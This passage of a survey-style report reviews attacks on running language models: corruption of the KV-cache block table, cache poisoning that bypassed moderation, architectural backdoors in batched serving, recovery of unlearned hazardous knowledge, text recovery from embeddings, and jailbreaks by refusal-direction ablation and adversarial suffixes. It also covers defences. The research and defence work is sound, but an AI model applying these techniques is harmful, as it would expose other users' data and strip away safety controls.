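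BlockJack changes the record of which request the cached values belong to, but not the values themselves. vLLM, a widely used program for serving a model to many users, divides the cache into blocks, which held 16 tokens each in these experiments. It keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request. If one number in that table changes, a request reads another request's block.

In one test, a user asked about treatment for stage 2 lung cancer while the attacker asked about flu. After Wang and colleagues changed one entry in the attacker's part of the table, the attacker received advice about stage 2 lung cancer. The attack can also change the advice a user receives. A user with crushing chest pain and a numb left arm was normally told to seek help immediately. When the model instead read the attacker's description of mild pain after eating, it suggested food and stress as possible causes.

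Wang and colleagues repeated the second kind of attack with 248 medical scenarios and seven models, and had five other language models judge the answers. Depending on the model and the judge, 5.2–41.1% of the answers recommended less urgent care while still appearing to fit the question. The judges disagreed a lot. For one small Llama model, the figure was 5.2% according to one judge and 31.9% according to another, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the attack works than of how often it works.

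The researchers produced these answers by changing the table in software. They also tried real Rowhammer on one computer running a small model in vLLM on its main processor. They extracted the victim's text in 3 of 10 campaigns and altered the victim's answer in 8 of 10. However, they used a kernel module, which requires administrator rights, to move the table to a vulnerable place in memory, and they paused vLLM during the hammering. They separately tested a method that didn't use the module, and the table landed in the right place in 36 of 302 attempts. The attack is physically possible, but nobody has carried it out from start to finish as an unprivileged user.

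Another attack on the cache needs no hardware fault. Serving software reuses cached states when a new request matches an earlier one, and it finds matches by comparing short codes computed from the requests. Wang and colleagues describe work by Wu and others, published in 2026, in which an attacker sent ordinary requests that had the same codes as different requests. Later requests reused states the attacker had prepared, which let the attacker poison the cache and get around content moderation.

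This attacker needed only the service's public interface and did not have to breach the host. The model worked from the wrong internal states even though the victim's prompt and the model's weights were unchanged. Developers can fix the flaw by conventional means, using codes that are harder to forge, and vLLM has since adopted countermeasures.

### Architectural backdoors

Sharing a server can also expose users to each other through the model's calculations. To use the hardware efficiently, a server groups several users' requests into a batch and runs them through the model together. Each user's numbers should stay in their own part of the batch.

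Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, a study from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, broke this separation by editing a model's computation graph, the list of its operations and how they connect. The added operations do nothing until a request starts with a secret trigger. The attacker can then do one of three things to another user in the same batch:

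- A "set" attack gives the victim the output for the attacker's request.
- A "get" attack gives the attacker a copy of the victim's output.
- A "steer" attack changes the victim's internal states so that the model tends to answer in a way the attacker wants.

Set and get attacks always work once triggered, because they copy memory between users. Steering is less reliable. The researchers tested it on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, partly by trying to make them repeat the user's prompt in their answers, where an attacker could steal it. When steered at the most effective layers, the models repeated the prompt in 88–100% of tests, compared with 5–8% for the unaltered models, but steering at some other layers worked much less often.

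As with a malicious steering file, the attacker doesn't have to break into the server, because the operator installs the altered model. Küchler and colleagues think the main risk comes from third parties who convert models to other formats and upload them to public libraries. An operator who accepted only files signed by the original developer would avoid those copies. A signature from the third party would show who converted the model, but not whether the conversion was honest.

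The Batch Isolation Checker is a defence based on information-flow control, an established technique for tracking where data can go inside a program. It gives each user's input a numbered label and follows the labels through every operation in the model's computation graph. For each value, it stores only the smallest and largest labels of the inputs that could have influenced it. A value from user 3 starts as (3, 3), and multiplying it by a weight leaves the pair unchanged, because weights belong to no user. Adding a value from user 7 gives (3, 7). The two numbers now differ, which shows that the users' data have mixed. They will still differ after any later operation, because the minimum never rises and the maximum never falls. If every output has only the label of the user who will receive it, the graph keeps the users' data separate.

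The researchers ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. It proved 361 of them safe and found leaks in 269, while the other 1,050 received neither verdict. The leaks were accidental and came from dynamic quantization, which saves computing time by rounding numbers to one of 256 levels. Those levels were set from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. If one user's values lie between −1 and 1 but another user's reach 100, the levels end up about 0.4 apart and the first user's numbers lose most of their detail. Küchler and colleagues say this would be hard to exploit, but it means that one user's request can alter another's activations even when nobody is attacking.

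Each safety proof applies to one fixed input size, so an operator has to check every version in use. The proofs also assume that the server handles the key-value cache correctly outside the graph. BlockJack violates that assumption, so a model that passed the checker could still be vulnerable to it.

### What the usual defences cover

A checksum of the model file detects changes to the file, but it does not detect a bit that flips in memory after the model has loaded. Recomputing the checksum from the weights in memory would detect the flip, but this doesn't work for activations, which have no known correct value to compare against. BlockJack leaves every cache block intact, so even a checksum for each block would match.

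The table of blocks is different because the software can determine what it should contain. After Wang and colleagues reported BlockJack, the developers of vLLM and of Sonar, a related program, wrote patches that keep a second record of each request's blocks and compare it with the table before using the table. The patches rejected every corruption in the researchers' tests but somewhat reduced speed.

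Error-correcting memory stores extra bits so that it can repair small errors. The GPUThor experiments indicate that the A6000 stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error somewhere else, and the attempted repair then flips a fourth bit. This protection would have corrected the single flips in GPUHammer, where Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning tasks by 3–10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. They note that systems leave it off by default. It doesn't protect against cache collisions or architectural backdoors, because in those attacks the memory correctly stores what the software wrote.

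**Trusted execution environments** keep other programs, and even the operating system, from reading or changing what runs inside them. They can therefore protect a model even after an intruder has taken over the rest of the host, which access control cannot do. Nvidia's version also assigns whole GPUs to one customer, so the GPUHammer attack fails because it needs to share memory with another customer's program. But a trusted environment protects whatever the operator loads into it, including a model with an architectural backdoor. Küchler and colleagues warn that their attack might bypass the confidentiality guarantees of environments that batch requests from several parties.

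One way to isolate users is to give each customer a separate copy of the serving software, with its own cache and table. A corrupted entry in BlockJack could then point only to the same customer's data. An architectural backdoor couldn't affect other customers, because none would share the batch, but it could still distort that customer's own answers. This isolation is expensive because customers no longer share batches or cached text. It also doesn't prevent bit flips if the copies share memory chips. Some Nvidia GPUs can divide the memory between customers, which blocks the GPUHammer attack.

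### How much access an attacker needs

The more control an attacker wants, the further they need to breach the host. Adding a steering vector means changing thousands of numbers by exact amounts, usually for every token. Rowhammer is a poor tool for this because it flips only a few bits, in places the attacker can't freely choose. An attacker who wants this precision has to take over the host or persuade the operator to load something malicious.

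Attackers do not always have to breach the host before they can change a running model's memory. Removing a model's refusals took an ordinary account on a shared GPU, and poisoning a cache took only access to the public interface. The hardware attacks worked in laboratories, on particular cards and often with error correction off, so they are a limited threat for now.

Ordinary computer security can handle much of the problem of tampering with a running model, provided that the people responsible for security know how the model runs. Harder-to-forge codes, a second copy of the block table and information-flow control all come from that field. The difficulty is knowing where to apply them. A team that protected stored parameters and the model's inputs and outputs, as the OWASP AI Exchange advises for runtime poisoning, could still leave the block table unchecked and let users' data mix within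 a batch.

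## The view that attacks on representations are a class of their own

Security teams might be less likely to overlook a model's internal states if taxonomies gave attacks on those states their own category. The argument for this is that these attacks differ from poisoning and adversarial inputs in what the attacker changes, what traces the change leaves and which defences work.

Checks on the training data, weights and inputs don't reveal a hostile vector that the serving software adds to the activations at run time. To find it, a defender needs a record of the activations or of what the software did to them. Different defences are suitable too, including monitoring activations and training a model to cope with disturbances to them.

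### Input space, latent space and weight space

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) draws the division most clearly. It sorts attacks by whether the attacker works on the input space (the prompt), the latent space (the activations) or the weight space, which match the input, activation and weight routes almost exactly. One of its latent-space attacks is close to an input-space attack, because it alters the vectors that the prompt's tokens turn into before the first layer. The attacker starts from a normal prompt, but the altered vectors no longer correspond to any text that a user could type.

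Che and colleagues group attacks on the latent and weight spaces together as "model tampering", so even their scheme doesn't give activations a top-level category of their own. They mainly distinguish attackers who can only send prompts from those who can get at the model itself.

Che and colleagues aimed to improve safety tests. Before releasing a model, a developer usually has testers look for prompts that bring out harmful behaviour. If the testers find some, the developer knows that the model can behave at least that badly, but a prompt nobody tried might do worse. Trying every prompt is impossible because there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Engineers have a similar problem with buildings, so they design for loads several times heavier than they expect. Che and colleagues propose doing the same for language models by giving testers more power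 than most attackers would have.

Activations are also easier to search than prompts. An activation can take any value, so a program can calculate which small adjustment would help the attack most. There is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", so a program searching for a hostile prompt has to swap whole tokens and test the result. In these experiments, the two most effective prompt attacks needed between 2,560 and 25,600 runs of the model. The latent-space attacks needed 600, plus 600 backward passes to calculate the adjustments.

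### Bringing back forgotten knowledge

Most of the experiments tested unlearning. Che and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and trained copies of it to forget hazardous biology. They used eight unlearning methods, saved eight versions from each, and added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65. They measured how much of the hazardous knowledge remained with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores about 25%.

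A model that has forgotten everything would do badly on these questions, so the researchers also took general ability into account:

unlearning score = (drop in hazardous-biology accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

A model that lost all its knowledge of hazardous biology and nothing else would score 1. The best method, representation rerouting, trains the model so that hazardous topics produce internal states unrelated to the ones they produced before. It cut accuracy on hazardous biology from 70% to 26% and general ability by about one point, for a score of (44 − 1) / (70 − 25), or 0.96.

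The researchers attacked these models in 11 ways. Five of the attacks used prompts, from automated token searches to a handwritten introduction. Four changed the weights, by deleting the least important 15% of them or fine-tuning the model on a small amount of text. The other two, the one on the token vectors and one that changed activations at layer 5, were latent-space attacks.

The layer-5 attack altered only the vectors for a fixed sentence that introduced each question. It used the same change for every question and kept that change below a set size. Without these limits, an attacker could force the model to print the right letter, which would not show that the model retained any knowledge of biology.

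The table gives accuracy on the hazardous questions for the original model and four of the eight methods.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM (imitates ignorance of the topic) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU (disturbs activations on hazardous text) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
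| TAR (trained to resist tampering) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

After representation rerouting, the best prompt attack recovered only two points, while tampering recovered 40, so a tester who tried only prompts might have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. TAR was the most resistant defence, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble producing fluent text.

Fine-tuning was especially effective, so the last column is better evidence about attacks on weights than about attacks on activations. The latent-space attacks were more useful for predicting how well other attacks would work.

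### Estimating the worst case

Models that were vulnerable to latent-space attacks tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks as well. A tester could therefore use latent-space attacks to judge which models are likely to be vulnerable to prompts that nobody has invented yet. Fine-tuning gave something closer to an upper limit on what prompt attacks could recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks, though a cleverer prompt could still recover more than fine-tuning did.

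To test this, the UK AI Security Institute contributed a prompt attack, and only the researchers affiliated with the institute knew its details. Fine-tuning still matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The results of the latent-space attacks were only weakly related to those of the institute's attack. Pruning and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text remained better predictors of its results.

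Che and colleagues also tried to predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks from its results under a few other attacks. With four attacks as predictors, having tampering attacks among them improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Including tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average result. The gain is modest, but the worst case matters most to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release.

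The researchers repeated the comparison for refusals, using nine versions of the same Llama model. Fine-tuning again beat the prompt attacks on eight of the nine, and the exception was a model already trained to comply with harmful requests. With so few models, they found no clear correlation between tampering and prompt attacks. All the models in both sets of experiments came from one original, so other models may behave differently.

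### Do the three spaces behave differently?

Che and colleagues measured how well each of the 11 attacks worked on each of the 65 models, and found that three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation. They take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related weaknesses. The results only partly fit the view that latent-space attacks are a natural class. If they were, one might expect them to succeed and fail on the same models as each other, and on different models from other attacks.

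The strongest pattern separated fine-tuning on biology text from all the other attacks, including the latent-space ones. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text resembled some prompt attacks more than it did the other kinds of fine-tuning. Prompt attacks and latent-space attacks were even more alike than the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology text, one of which changed all the weights and the other only a small add-on. The clearest division in the data therefore separates some weight-space attacks from others, and there is no comparable division between activation attacks and prompt attacks.

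On the other hand, the prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97), while correlations involving tampering attacks were generally weaker and more varied. Testers therefore learn something from tampering that they would not learn from another prompt attack. This is a good reason to include latent-space attacks in a test, but a weaker reason to treat them as a separate class. The argument for a separate class has to depend on the traces and the defences.

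### Recovering text from embeddings

A class defined by its target would also cover an attacker who reads internal representations without changing them. Researchers have studied such attacks most closely on embeddings. An embedding model turns a passage into one vector, and passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application stores the vectors for a company's documents in a database, finds those closest to a user's question and gives the matching passages to a chat model.

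An attacker can recover text from an embedding, even though a list of 1,536 numbers looks harmless to a person. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), Song and Raghunathan first showed that an attacker could recover the words of a passage without their order. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and others recovered much more of the text with a new method called Vec2Text.

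Vec2Text reconstructs a text from its embedding by repeated guessing. One network, trained on many pairs of texts and embeddings, makes a first guess from the target embedding alone. Vec2Text then embeds that guess. A second network takes the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two, and proposes a better guess. The process repeats until the guess's embedding stops getting closer to the target.

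Cosine similarity is the usual measure of the match. For vectors of length 1, it is the same multiply-and-add sum that measures how far an activation extends along a direction. Suppose the target is (0.6, 0.8) and the first guess has the embedding (1, 0). Their similarity is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. If the second guess has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the similarity rises to 0.96, which suggests the text is now close.

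In its best reported setting, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. It also recovered full names from a set of clinical notes.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the same method to newer commercial models. They used 800 texts of 60–80 characters in each of five categories and allowed up to five corrections. The table shows how often the recovered text matched the original, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

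| Embedding model | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base (an older open model) | 14.8% | 11.1% |

These figures are lower than 92%, but they come from different texts and settings, so they don't show that newer embeddings are safer. The health-related texts were requests to a chatbot, often with stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to guess. Short pieces of computer code were the hardest to recover. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once and did not measure how often it recovered names or numbers, so the results are little help in estimating the risk to a particular patient.

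The attacker in this experiment needed a stolen copy of the vectors and the ability to send text to the same embedding service, which is open to any customer, but no access to the inside of any model. Training the attack on the OpenAI model took about two and a half days on five workstation GPUs. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that avoids this training, works on any text embedding and needs few queries, though it aims to recover the key meaning rather than the exact words.

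A sceptic could reasonably call all this database theft, because the embedding is the finished output of one model and the thief never touches a running chat model. But treating it as ordinary theft is safe only if the database's owner knows that text can be recovered from the vectors. A company that deletes its customers' messages but keeps the embeddings may believe it has complied with a data retention rule when much of the text is still recoverable.

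### Recovering text from hidden states

Hidden states, the activations inside a language model, are a better test of whether reading representations belongs in the class. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino et al., 2025) cites work showing that different inputs produce different hidden states. In principle, the hidden states therefore identify the input, although an attacker still has to find it.

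In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reconstruct text from the last-layer states of GPT-2, an early, small language model from OpenAI. Their method adjusts a blend of tokens until it produces nearly the same last-layer state as the unknown text, then chooses an actual token. They conclude that GPT-2's last-layer states are as sensitive as the original text.

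*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) argues against the idea that deeper layers hide the input better because they are further from it. It presents four attacks, covering both attackers who know the model's weights and attackers who don't. The researchers tested them on medical dialogues and requests for programming help. If a phone ran the first half of a model and sent the resulting activations to a server for the second half, the server's owner could try to recover what the user had typed.

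Other attackers might not need direct access to the activations. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes how to infer a hidden state from the physical signals of a device running a model locally. A second network then reconstructs the prompt from that one vector of 2,048 numbers. To train this network, the researchers ran prompts through a public copy of the model and recorded the hidden states. The attack targets a representation, but its first step is a classic side-channel attack, so the work also supports the view that ordinary security matters a lot.

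A model's published probabilities can reveal much the same information. A model computes its scores for the next token by multiplying its last hidden vector by a table of weights:

scores = W × h

If a model has 100,000 possible tokens but only 4,000 numbers in h, the 100,000 scores contain no more information than those 4,000 numbers. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025) uses this fact to compress the probabilities from several steps of an answer without loss, and then reconstructs the hidden prompt from them. In one test, this method recovered the exact prompt 60% of the time, compared with 17% for the previous best method.

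Skapars and colleagues also worked from the scores and recovered inputs of up to 17 tokens with no false positives, though their attacker needs the model's weights as well. These results make the boundary of the proposed class harder to draw. An attacker who collects probabilities through a public interface has only query access, which existing taxonomies already cover, but those probabilities are almost a copy of an internal state.

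### Noise and its cost

The obvious defence is to add random noise to the vectors before storing or sending them. Differential privacy is a way of choosing the amount of noise to put a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn from the noisy vectors. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* tested such a defence on hidden states. The attack still recovered text very similar in meaning to the original, even when there was enough noise to make the model's answers significantly worse.

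This trade-off is hard to escape because a search system needs similar texts to have similar vectors, and an attacker uses the same property to tell whether a guess is getting closer. Noise that preserves the search results will probably preserve the general meaning too, though it may hide exact names and numbers. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* recommends taking the same precautions with embeddings as with the raw text, which in practice means restricting who can read them.

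Defences against reading a model's activations differ from defences against altering them. Even a perfect check for altered activations would not stop a thief from copying them. This weakens the claim that attacks on representations belong together because they need the same defences. A class that included both kinds of attack would have to separate them at the next level, much as NIST separates privacy attacks from integrity attacks.

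### OWASP's category for embeddings

One widely used list already has a heading for a kind of representation. OWASP's GenAI Security Project publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for applications that use language models, and OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers the vectors in RAG systems. It names five risks:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to embeddings that contain sensitive information.
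- Information leaks between users who share a database, or sources in it contradict each other.
- An attacker recovers the source text from embeddings.
- Someone poisons the documents that the system retrieves.
- Retrieval changes the model's behaviour in unwanted ways, for example by making its advice less sympathetic.

OWASP thus puts reading and writing under one heading, and the examples it gives are rather mixed. Its example of poisoning is a CV with instructions for the model to recommend the candidate, written in white text on a white background. This is indirect prompt injection, and the embedding plays only a small part in it. The example about unsympathetic advice involves no attacker.

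The entry recommends access control, checks on the sources of documents, reviews when combining data, and logs of what the system retrieves. Access control is the main protection against someone who wants to recover text. The entry doesn't recommend adding noise to the vectors or changing them in any other way.

OWASP's category covers stored vectors and the documents behind them, but not the activations of the chat model that reads those documents. A heading based on a component can still be useful, because a company with a vector database knows at once that the entry applies to it. Reading embeddings and planting documents can be more closely linked than in OWASP's examples. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* describes work in which Li and others recovered the embeddings of individual tokens and then used them to plant hostile documents in a search system.

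### Who would use these attacks?

The main objection to a separate class is that changing a model's activations is mostly useful to evaluators. Someone who can do it usually has a copy of the model and could fine-tune it instead. Fine-tuning was more effective in the experiments by Che and colleagues, and its effects last, whereas a steering vector works only while the software keeps adding it to the activations. A criminal with an open model would therefore have little reason to prefer changing activations.

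This objection is largely right about people who run their own copies of a model, though some may prefer steering because it needs no training. It is less convincing for attackers who don't control the weights. An outsider who poisons a shared cache through the public interface can't fine-tune the victim's model, and neither can someone who only publishes a malicious steering file. The objection also doesn't apply to attacks that read representations, since an attacker with stolen embeddings has no model to fine-tune.

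It is harder to establish how often these attacks happen outside the laboratory. The cache and steering attacks by Wang, Aidakhmetov and their colleagues and the experiments on recovering text were all research demonstrations. For its 2026 LLM Top 10, OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real security incidents for the first time. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security company, reports 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for the rest. Vector and embedding weaknesses fell from eighth place to ninth, with their scope unchanged.

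That ranking does not measure how common attacks on representations are. The category includes poisoned documents and accidental leaks as well as the recovery of text, and Invicti gives no separate count for it. None of the ten categories is specific to activation tampering, so such an incident could fall under supply chain or model poisoning.

Low incident counts can mislead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incident numbers alone, which OWASP attributes to security teams' efforts to stop it. For activations, a low count could instead mean that attacks went unnoticed. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which can include only what someone has noticed and reported, and an attack that leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged is easy to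 miss.

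## The view that all attacks pass through representations

Hostile prompts, edited weights and steering vectors reach a model by different routes, but each normally changes the answer by changing the activations from which the model computes it. On this view, attacks take effect in the representation layer, meaning all of a model's internal states, and this matters more than how the attacks are categorised. Defences placed in that layer might work whichever route the attacker chose.

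Not all attacks pass through a model's representations. Stealing a model or a database of embeddings changes no internal state, and neither does replacing an answer after the model has produced it. Attacks that do change a model's behaviour pass through its representations almost by definition, because a model can't compute different outputs from the same final activations unless someone has altered the last step of the calculation. A defender also needs to know which states change, when they change and whether the change looks unusual. Much of the early evidence comes from three experiments on image classifiers and one on chat models.

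### Matching another image's representation

Most evasion attacks try to produce a wrong label. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) instead tried to produce a particular internal representation, a technique known as feature matching. They took two pictures, a source and a guide, and searched for a small change to the source that would bring its activations at one layer as close as possible to the guide's. No pixel could change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the altered picture still looked like the source to a person. In one example, an altered picture of a car produced almost the same activations as a picture of a dog.

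The researchers tried this on 100 random pairs of images with the Caffenet classifier, matching activations near the end of the network. The search did not use labels, but the classifier gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's. On other networks, the attack produced the guide's label in 97–100% of cases. An image made for one network also fooled the others about half the time, though they usually didn't give it the guide's label.

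With the 10-point limit, altering the source image cut the distance between its representation and the guide's to an average of 12% of the original distance. At an early layer, the same limit cut it only to 66%. The method worked nearly as well on some untrained networks with random weights, so the weakness may come partly from the structure of deep networks. The method often failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution images.

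Sabour and colleagues also found that the copied representations did not look unnatural. In 71 of 100 pairs on Caffenet, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the representations of real images. Adversarial images designed only to get a wrong label had less natural representations. A defender who inspected only the matched layer would therefore see what looked like an ordinary dog. The earlier layers still resembled the source, so a mismatch between layers might reveal the attack, but the researchers left detection to future work.

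Conventional evasion attacks also change a model's internal representations. According to *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017), many adversarial images had representations unusually far from those of their original class, and most had moved towards the class the attacker wanted. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) showed that it is easy to find images that look completely different to a person but have similar representations in a standard network. Similar activations are therefore weak evidence that two inputs are alike.

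### Poisoned images that collide with a target

In feature matching, the attacker alters the image that the classifier misclassifies. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) applies a similar idea to the training data. The attacker poisons that data so that the classifier later misclassifies an image the attacker never altered.

Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label a particular photo of a fish as a dog. The attacker takes a picture of a dog, the base image, and looks for a slightly altered version x that makes this sum small:

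‖f(x) − f(target)‖² + β‖x − base‖²

Here f(x) is the activations at the next-to-last layer, called the image's position in feature space. The first term is the squared distance between the poisoned image and the fish in that space. The second keeps the poisoned image looking like the original dog, and β sets its weight. In this attack, called a feature collision, a person correctly labels the poisoned image "dog", but a classifier trained on it may then treat the surrounding part of feature space, including the fish's position, as belonging to dogs.

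The attack worked best against transfer learning, in which a developer takes someone else's trained model, freezes most of its layers and retrains the rest for a new task. Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an image model on 900 dogs, 900 fish and one poisoned image. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target, and the attack always succeeded. Accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%.

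The perfect score depended on the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights but only 1,801 training images, so it could fit all of them, including the poisoned one. The attacker also knew the model's weights. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) calls feature collision reliable when the attacker has this knowledge, but different networks turn the same image into different features, so a collision in one network may not occur in another.

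When the researchers retrained all the layers of a smaller network, a single poisoned image no longer worked. The early layers learned to distinguish it from the target, and its representation moved back among those of its own class. To prevent this, they used 50 poisoned images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisoned images were dogs. In a separate test with airplanes and frogs, it succeeded 70% of the time on the airplanes classified with the lowest confidence, compared with 53% on random ones.

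These two cases show a problem with the idea that every attack takes effect in the representations. When only the last layer is retrained, the fish's representation stays the same, because the layers that produce it are frozen. The attack instead rotates the boundary between dogs and fish by 23 degrees on average. When the whole network is retrained, the boundary hardly moves, and the target's representation shifts across it.

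Monitoring the classifier's activations during use would therefore reveal nothing odd about the fish in the first case. The defender would have to look at the training data, where an image labelled "dog" has the representation of a fish. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) proposes checking whether each training image's label matches the labels of its neighbours in feature space.

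### Backdoors tied to an intermediate layer

Transfer learning can disable an ordinary backdoor, which ties a trigger to one of the model's output labels, because a developer who adapts the model to a new task replaces those labels. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) avoided this obstacle by tying the trigger to a representation in an earlier layer. They called the result a latent backdoor.

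The original model is called the teacher and the adapted one the student. Suppose the attacker wants a future face-recognition system to mistake other people for a certain politician. The attacker alters the teacher's weights so that any image with the trigger, a small square in the corner, produces nearly the same activations at an intermediate layer as a photo of the politician. The teacher has no label for the politician, so testing its labels won't reveal the backdoor. If a developer later builds a student that recognises the politician and leaves the altered layers frozen, the developer unknowingly completes the backdoor, because the student learns to connect those activations with the politician's name.

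The researchers tested this on four tasks. Accuracy here means the share of normal images that the student classified correctly.

| Task | Attack success rate, several images of the target | Attack success rate, one image of the target | Accuracy, infected teacher | Accuracy, clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
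| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

Yao and colleagues describe the accuracies as comparable, but the face student lost more than five percentage points, a drop that a careful developer might notice. The attack also worked outside the laboratory's datasets. With pictures of politicians from the internet, a backdoor for one politician succeeded 99.8% of the time, but the rate fell to 60% when the same teacher contained backdoors for nine politicians.

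They then tried several defences on the face task:

- Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that pushes every image towards the same label. It reconstructed a pattern quite different from the real trigger. The researchers suspect that it failed because it searches from the input all the way to the label, while this backdoor ends at an intermediate layer.
- Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that contribute least and then retrains the model. It weakened the attack only at a heavy cost, with accuracy eventually falling below 11.5%.
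- Blurring the input reduced the attack's success rate to below 20%, but accuracy on normal images fell below 65%.
- Retraining more of the student worked. The backdoor was at layer 14 of 16, and retraining any earlier layer reduced its success rate to zero.

The last defence has a drawback too, because a developer who uses transfer learning often has too little data to retrain many layers well. The developer must also guess where the backdoor is, and a more capable attacker might place it in an earlier layer. Still, the experiment supports looking inside the model, since a search using only inputs and labels failed to find the trigger.

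### Refusal in 13 chat models

Similar work on chat models has focused on the refusal direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used the usual method of subtracting the average activations on 128 harmless requests from those on 128 harmful ones. They calculated this difference at every layer and at several token positions after the request, then used further prompts to choose the vector that best controlled refusal.

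They tested it in two ways. Adding the vector to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. One model, asked for three benefits of yoga, replied that it couldn't help because yoga might be dangerous. The opposite test, called ablation, removed the direction from every layer and every token:

x′ = x − (x · r)r

Here r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and x · r measures how far x extends along it. If r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then x · r is 2, so ablation subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). That vector has no component along r, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Because the amount subtracted depends on x, ablation always removes exactly the component along r, unlike subtracting a fixed vector.

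The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before ablation and far fewer afterwards. Arditi and colleagues also showed that a change to the weights has exactly the same effect, and used this change to compare their method with other jailbreaks on 159 harmful requests. On three Qwen models, the attack success rate was 78–84%, compared with 7–10% when the requests were sent without a jailbreak. On three Llama 2 models, it was 4–23% with the default system prompt and 61–80% without it, and an attacker who has the weights can leave the system prompt out.

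The models lost little general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science questions and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions, such as those about conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

### What an adversarial suffix does to the refusal direction

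The same researchers also studied adversarial suffixes, which attack a model through its input. An adversarial suffix is a string of text, usually meaningless to a person, that makes a model comply with a forbidden request when added to the end of it. The researchers ran a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters on 128 harmful requests, each in three versions: unchanged, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length.

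The activations at the last token had a large component along the refusal direction when the requests were unchanged or had a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, this component fell to about the level for harmless requests. The eight attention heads (parallel attention calculations within a layer) that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the request itself. The adversarial suffix shifted their attention to the suffix, and they contributed much less to refusal.

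This is probably the best evidence for the view that attacks pass through representations. Typing a strange string and subtracting a vector both weaken the same direction, so a defender might counter both attacks by monitoring that direction or making refusal less dependent on it. However, the evidence comes from one suffix on one small model, and Arditi and colleagues warn that what they call the refusal direction might represent something like harm or danger instead.

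### One direction or several?

Later work has confirmed that a single direction can control refusal, but has also found several such directions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained a direction instead of calculating it from averages. The training favoured a direction that caused refusals when added to the activations and stopped refusals when removed, and it penalised changes to the answers to harmless requests. On TruthfulQA, removing the trained direction did 40% less damage on average than removing the calculated one.

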